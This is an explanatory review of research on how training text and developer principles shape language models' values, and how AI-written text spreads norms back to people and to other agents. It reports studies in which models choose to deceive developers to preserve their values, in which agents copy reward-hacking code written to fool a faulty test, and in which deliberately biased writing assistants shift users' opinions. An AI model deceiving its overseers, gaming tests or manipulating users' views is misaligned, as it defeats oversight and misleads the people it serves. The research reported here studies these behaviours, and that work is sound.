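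Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces the penalty most. Storing a fact reduces the penalty in proportion to *f*, the fact's share of the text. Using the same capacity for patterns in web text brings a benefit that shrinks as the model's size, *M*, grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. A fact is therefore worth storing only if *f* exceeds a threshold proportional to

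1/*M*<sup>α + 1</sup>,

where α describes how quickly larger models improve on web text. Below the threshold, the best use of the capacity is to store none of the fact. Gu and colleagues measured the exponent α + 1 at about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. It also helps to concentrate the text on fewer facts. When they kept real Wikipedia biographies at 10% of the text but discarded half of the people, the model learned four times as many facts, because each remaining one appeared twice as often.

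These experiments tested facts and a simple mathematical task, not values. A person's birthplace appears only in text about that person and needs its own storage, whereas a norm can affect thousands of unrelated texts. Some norms also take little room to store, such as the choice between "Kyiv" and "Kiev". A widespread norm is therefore probably far above the threshold for any large model, but the customs of a small community may fall below it, and a model could miss them completely. A developer who tests new text on a small model first might wrongly conclude that the text has no effect.

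### One per cent of text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models behave worse because so much of their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. The team trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, which were about 9% of the total. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

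They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its values. They based some scenarios on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. The added documents dealt only with the article scenarios.

| Training text | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
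|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked just as well on scenarios the new documents didn't cover. Adding bad examples had only a modest effect, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained plenty of them.

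Part of the difference remained after all four models had the same post-training, in which developers train a model further on sample conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model trained with bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because early contact with bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to train away.

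Timing mattered as well as quantity. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only near the end of pretraining, using about a tenth as many documents. After post-training, a model trained on these examples only in the last 1% of pretraining made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. If this holds for other norms, recent text could have more influence than its share of the training text suggests when developers train on it last.

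Changing 1% of a corpus may not be enough for every norm. The added text included about 2,800 documents on good behaviour for each article scenario, nearly all supporting the same choice. Ordinary text rarely discusses those situations, so the new documents probably made up most of the text about them despite being a tiny part of the corpus. Tice and colleagues also tried only one amount throughout pretraining, so their results can't show whether conduct changes smoothly or suddenly as the amount rises. Their models were small, they trained each version once, and choosing between two printed options is much simpler than acting in the world.

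For political views, the evidence is less direct. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the training text from several open models. All the datasets leaned left, and the stances in them correlated strongly with the models' own, in most cases before any post-training. Since no dataset leaned right, we can't infer from the study what views a model trained on mostly right-leaning text would express. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that later training on a smaller dataset changed models' scores on a political questionnaire, but that political and non-political datasets had the same effect. Perhaps models pick up their political leanings mainly in pretraining. The questionnaire may also be a poor measure, since small changes in wording altered the scores.

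### Models with only old text

The largest possible change is to replace the whole corpus. The developers' page *talkie 13b*, from talkie-lm, describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text from before 1931. The developers also made a modern counterpart with the same design and amount of computation for comparison.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had the old model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences on subjects such as contraception, interracial marriage and married women's paid work. The models took opposite sides on ten. For example, the old model completed the sentence about striking a misbehaving child with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse." The researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, so the result doesn't measure how much morality in general has changed. Eight of the sentences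 came from old Gallup polls, and the old model sided with the majority in five of them. Those polls were taken in the years after the model's training text ends, so opinion may already have changed by then.

Text is not the only difference between these two models, because GPT-5.5 is also far more capable and has had much more post-training. In 94 of 300 early attempts, it commented on the question instead of taking a side, and the researchers had to restrict its answers. The old model's modern twin is a cleaner comparison, and *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Asked to recognise the missing part of a passage, the old model was right 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. Replacing modern training text with old text more than doubled the score, though the questions tested the period's language and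 reasoning more than its morals.

In free writing, however, commercial models were better than the historical ones at answering as a writer of a given time and place would, although none was fully convincing. Modern models can therefore write from an older point of view when prompted to, even though they don't by default.

Excluding modern text completely is difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that the old model could name the US president of 1936, so some later information must have reached it. They trained their own model on text from 1700 to 1913. Ordinary sample conversations in post-training would have brought modern habits back, so they limited the sample answers to words from a passage of the period, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". One version used just 1,000 such examples.

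### Answering from an earlier year

Ordinary corpora mix text from many years, and a model's default answers may come from the middle of that range. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions whose correct answers had changed several times since 2000. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched 2019. The newest facts had probably appeared in too little text to displace the older ones.

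Adding the year and some sample answers to the prompt made the model more accurate. Further training on answers that were correct for 2022 worked better, raising accuracy for that year by up to 62%, even though the questions mentioned no date. Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 training questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly. The training therefore mostly changed which of its existing answers the model gave first, and this change carried over to questions about other subjects. The same method, applied to 2010, nearly tripled accuracy for that year. A few thousand examples can therefore shift a model's default answers by years without any change to its original training text, at least for facts.

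Daryani and colleagues looked for a similar delay in values. For each of 36 countries, they identified the past survey that a model's answers most resembled when the prompt gave no year. On average, that survey was older than the country's latest one by 4.5 years for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures probably overstate the delay. A model can match the latest survey or an older one, but not a future one, so every error counts as delay. Each country had three or four surveys, and picking one at random would put a model about 1.2 surveys behind on average. The four models were 0.7 to 1.0 behind. Three of them also placed countries further towards tolerance and self-expression than the latest surveys did. Most of these countries had been moving in that direction, so the three models were ahead of the surveys on that dimension.

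The models understated change. In the ten countries with the clearest trends, they typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the change recorded by the surveys. Across all the countries that had changed, only Gemini and Claude showed any sign of tracking when the change happened, and Claude's result was barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.5 also showed signs of tracking the timing among the 14 countries with four surveys. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt did not bring the answers closer to that survey's results, but a prompt without a year already implies roughly the present. The study did not include the further training that worked for facts.

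### Principles written by the developer

Post-training also lets a developer choose a norm directly, much as the Spanish academy chose spellings. A developer's choice can take effect even faster than the academy's rulings did, because every copy of a new model has the same training. Suppose that the developer's principles settle a share *g* of a model's answers on some subject and the corpus settles the rest. If the new norm's share of the relevant text is *p*, its share of the model's answers is

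*gE* + (1 − *g*)*p*,

where *E* is 1 if the principles require the new norm and 0 if they forbid it. When *p* is 20% and *g* is 90%, the model follows the new norm 92% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. If the developer has no rule on the subject, the figure is 20%. This is only a rough picture, but it suggests that a corpus matters most where the principles are silent.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares a developer and a model to the parties to an incomplete contract, which can't specify what to do in every situation. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to score answers as those people would, and the model learns to earn high scores. The scores are reliable only for situations like those the people judged. Shared norms and the law fill the gaps in human contracts,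 and whatever a model learned in pretraining is likely to fill many of the gaps this method leaves.

The results of Tice and colleagues fit this account. The safety examples in their post-training mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, while their scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. The post-training included little about those situations, and the influence of the pretraining text remained.

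Developers also have to decide how detailed their principles should be. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Unlike a spelling rule, a value such as care has to be interpreted in each case. A model's answer may then depend more on how people have written about care, unless the developer also trains it on the reasons behind the value, which OpenAI says it is exploring.

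### Have models locked in old values?

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned of "value lock-in", in which a model preserves the norms of the time when it was trained and makes them harder to change. They imagined a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children, which excludes other families. They also noted that people had come to refer to doctors and lawyers as "she" or "they" as well as "he", and feared that models could hold back such changes.

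The warning applied to models that nobody updates. Weidinger and colleagues cited research in which training a model on newer text helped it handle text from a later period, but making it larger did not. Developers have since replaced their models often, and the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested in 2026 matched the latest surveys better, on average, than any earlier surveys. The evidence so far suggests that models do follow changes in values, but late and incompletely.

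Even an updated model learns from a corpus full of old text, and software that favours the most likely words will tend to hide a minority norm until it becomes common. A developer's written principles can overcome both obstacles, but they can also hold a model to an old norm after most writers have abandoned it, until the developer changes them. Weidinger and colleagues were also concerned that people would pick up a model's norms and repeat them in text used to train the next one.

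## What happens when language models write much of the new text?

People wrote nearly all the text in the studies of books and newspapers, but language models now write a large share of new text on the web. If a model keeps following an old norm after people have begun to drop it, its readers may copy the model.

### A third of new websites, or half of new articles

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues took 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran each page's longest paragraph through Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector. The share that Pangram classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release to roughly 35% by mid-2025.

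The researchers then tested six common complaints about AI text by checking whether each supposed effect grew in step with the amount of AI writing:

| Supposed effect | What they measured each month | Correlation with AI writing | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety of ideas | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| More cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
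| More false claims | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| More padding | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 | No |
| A uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No |

Anything else that changed gradually over the same three years would also correlate with AI writing, so direct comparisons of pages are more convincing. AI pages scored 0.70 for positive tone on average, and other pages scored 0.34. The evidence that AI pages are less varied is weaker. On a scale where identical texts score 1, their average similarity to one another was 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages. AI pages may resemble each other because they cover the same subjects, which would not mean that they express the same views.

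The other four complaints could still be partly right, because with 33 months of data a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant. Of the four, the disappearance of individual writing styles came closest to significance, and 83% of the American adults in the researchers' survey believed it was happening.

About half of new online articles are mostly AI-written, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). Graphite, a marketing agency, ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl through three detectors and averaged the results. The AI share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

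Graphite's figure is higher mainly because Graphite counted only articles and lists, which companies publish in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages of all kinds. They also dated each page by when the Archive first saved it, so some pages in their later samples may be older than ChatGPT. Graphite used publication dates. Graphite also classed a whole article by what made up most of it, while Dolezal and colleagues judged a page by one paragraph. Both figures are for new text. Across existing pages, old and new, Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on only about 10%.

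Graphite suggests that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search results. Alternatively, more writers may now be editing what a model drafts. The detectors missed fewer than 2% of AI articles on average in Graphite's tests, but those tests did not include edited drafts. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that people use AI to outline, redraft and correct, which means that many articles are partly human and partly AI work.

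Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones. If so, they make up well below half of what people read. Crawlers collect pages whether or not anyone reads them, so unread articles can still influence the next model.

### An author who never updates

To see how much a fixed author could matter, suppose that models write 35% of new text and always use the old form of some word. This is an illustration and not a forecast. In Amato and colleagues' equation for books, the models then make up the share *c* of authors committed to the old form. A share *g* of the remaining authors follow an institution that recommends the new form, and the rest copy current text. The new form's share settles at

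(1 − *c*)*g* / [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)].

| Other authors who follow the institution | Final share if 0.6% of text is fixed | If 35% is fixed | If 50% is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| 20%, as with the Spanish academy | 97% | 27% | 17% |
| 2%, as with American dictionaries | 77% | 4% | 2% |

The first column uses the share of committed authors that Amato and colleagues estimated for the academy's reforms. If models keep 35% of text in the old form, the new form can't pass 65% even if every human author switches at once. When most people copy what they read, the new form levels off far lower, because they keep reading the old form in the models' text and repeating it. In the middle row, human authors use the new form only 42% of the time.

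Real models differ from this imaginary author in several ways. Few of them use one form every time. If models write the new form in a share *m* of cases, the final share becomes

[(1 − *c*)*g* + *cm*] / [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)].

With 35% of text from models and *g* at 0.2, this equals 27% plus 73% of *m*. With *g* at 0.02, it is 4% plus 96% of *m*, so where institutions have little influence, the result depends almost entirely on the models' own habits.

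Those habits depend on the prompt. Someone who gives a model a draft containing "Kyiv" will probably get "Kyiv" back. If half of all AI text kept its users' choices, 17.5% of text would be fixed, and the final share in the middle row would rise from 27% to 49%.

Retraining matters more. If each new model reproduces the new form's share of its training text, the models slow the form's spread but no longer suppress it permanently. With *g* at 0.2 and no models, a new form starting from nothing passes half of new text in about four years. If models write 35% of the text and developers retrain them every year on the latest year's writing, it takes about five. If they retrain every year on a corpus whose average page is five years old, it takes about thirteen, partly because the models' own output enters the corpus and helps keep the old form common there. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the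 University of California, Berkeley, raised a related concern with Axios, asking where new knowledge will come from if people stop producing it independently of models.

Models may also favour the new norm. If 35% of text came from models that always used the new form, and no institution took sides, the form would rise from nothing to over 90% of text in six years, according to the equation. A developer's choice could then change a language faster than the Spanish academy did. This assumes that people copy whatever they read in exact proportion, including text they recognise as machine-written.

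### The rise and fall of "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for the word in speech, where nobody can paste in a model's text. They transcribed 931,450 podcast episodes and analysed the 824,634 that a trained classifier labelled as spontaneous speech. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT did not favour and that had followed the same trend before its release.

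Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate in science and technology podcasts. It was about 30% more common in education and business podcasts, though the education result was not quite significant, and slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The timing and the link to words ChatGPT favoured are good evidence that models influenced how people speak, though some speakers may have picked up the words from other people.

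Use of "delve" began to fall in about mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it ended up 15% below the estimate. By then the press had made the word a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models had largely stopped using it. This counts against two assumptions in the calculation above, because the model changed between releases and people seem to have avoided a word once it made them sound like a machine. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

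Yakura and colleagues also tested direct influence in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. One source was therefore enough to influence word choice, as in simple contagion. However, choosing "mug" carries no social risk, and the experiment followed people for a single session.

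### From wording to opinion

Opinions can also pass from models to people. In an early test, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both what these people wrote and the opinions they later reported in a survey.

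*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from two later experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position of an assistant that suggested how to complete their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas the program suggests.

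In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants, so the results show that assistants can influence people but not how much ordinary assistants do. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without adding any bias in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. A model then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had written.

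The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic on scales of 0 to 100. They also made writers seem more alike on most measures. Yet writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme had no reliable effect on either choice. When the team selected AI drafts that kept closer to the writer's position, writers liked the drafts less.

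The distortion was smaller but still present when the model had the writer's whole paragraph, which weakens the idea that prompts keep AI text faithful to its users. This is also a problem for anyone who studies norms through text, because if many people began to write with AI, public opinion would appear more confident and more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind. All three models distorted the writing in broadly the same directions, so it seems reasonable to treat them as a single source for this purpose.

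### Could people and models lock each other in?

If people learn from language models and the models learn from people, this loop could keep reinforcing existing beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system that advises *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person collects evidence and also consults the AI, whose answer combines everyone's current estimates. People treat this answer as independent evidence although it already includes their own estimates, so they count those estimates twice.

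Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight each person gives to the AI's. A trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>.

When this value is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and new evidence gradually leads everyone to the truth. When it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows faster than the evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer set by chance errors at the start. With 100 people, the value exceeds 1 once both weights are slightly above 0.1.

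This threshold looks easy to pass only because the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If it averages their views instead, λ<sub>1</sub> is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ<sub>2</sub>. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. Their theorem concerns questions with a true answer, which norms often lack, so the relevant prediction for norms is that variety will decline.

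To illustrate that decline, the researchers had 100 copies of a small language model hold opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's views. Opinions on every topic converged near one extreme. The result is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the people's messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers compared heavy users with themselves over time, all six measures indicated a loss after new versions, but only two of these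 results were statistically significant.

The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why variety fell. A new version of the chatbot gives different answers as soon as it is released, which could change what people ask next even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. The messages also show what people chose to discuss with a chatbot, which may differ from the range of views they hold.

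A laboratory study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, supports one part of the loop. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased program's answer. When the program disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. But the decline in the use of "delve" shows that people and developers can push back when they notice a model's habit, so lock-in is more likely for habits that nobody notices.

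### Conventions among AI agents

Models also read each other's text. Developers increasingly use them as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and often work in groups. Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming experiment with human players, has since run a similar game with agents.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five rounds, and the instructions did not mention a wider group. All four models tested still reached group-wide agreement, three of them within about 15 rounds.

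The groups preferred some letters even when individual agents did not, so testing one agent at a time would have missed the bias. In one test with the letters Q and M, new agents of one model chose M 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third round they chose it 56% of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had done well. Further rounds reinforced the difference.

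Ashery and colleagues found that the critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Groups of one model abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern with four other models and larger populations. In groups made up of copies of one model, committed agents could replace one particular word with another when they were only 3% of the group, but the reverse change took over 63%. For a more evenly matched pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. Critical mass therefore depends on which convention is being replaced and which is replacing it. This resembles the earlier calculation in which people's preferences for a name moved the critical mass from about 10% to 43%, except that here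 no one set the preferences in advance. Both studies used arbitrary labels and groups of identical agents, so the percentages are weak evidence about moral norms or mixed groups of people and machines.

### When agents copy cheating

A rule against cheating is closer to a norm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code. When agents using one model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of the same model with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

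Most of the effect came from the first example:

| Model | No accepted cheats seen | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If each example had added the same independent chance, three would have brought GPT-5.6 Terra to about 89%. The agents here showed no sign of waiting for several sources, which complex contagion would require. In networks of 256 agents, cheating also spread somewhat further through random ties than through clustered ones (34% against 26%), as expected from simple contagion. But with only 12 networks, that difference could be due to chance.

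Bicchieri's distinction between what others do and what they approve of helps interpret the other results. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that the example also gave agents a working method that they could use without inferring any norm. When honest teammates posted warnings in the networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when those teammates stayed silent.

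The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

None of these agents were retrained during the experiments, so a model can change its behavior between releases if it reads other authors' recent work before it writes. An assistant that looks up this week's newspapers might adopt their new spelling at once. But such a change may not last. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A habit picked up this way would mostly end with the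 conversation, unless a later model was trained on the text it produced.
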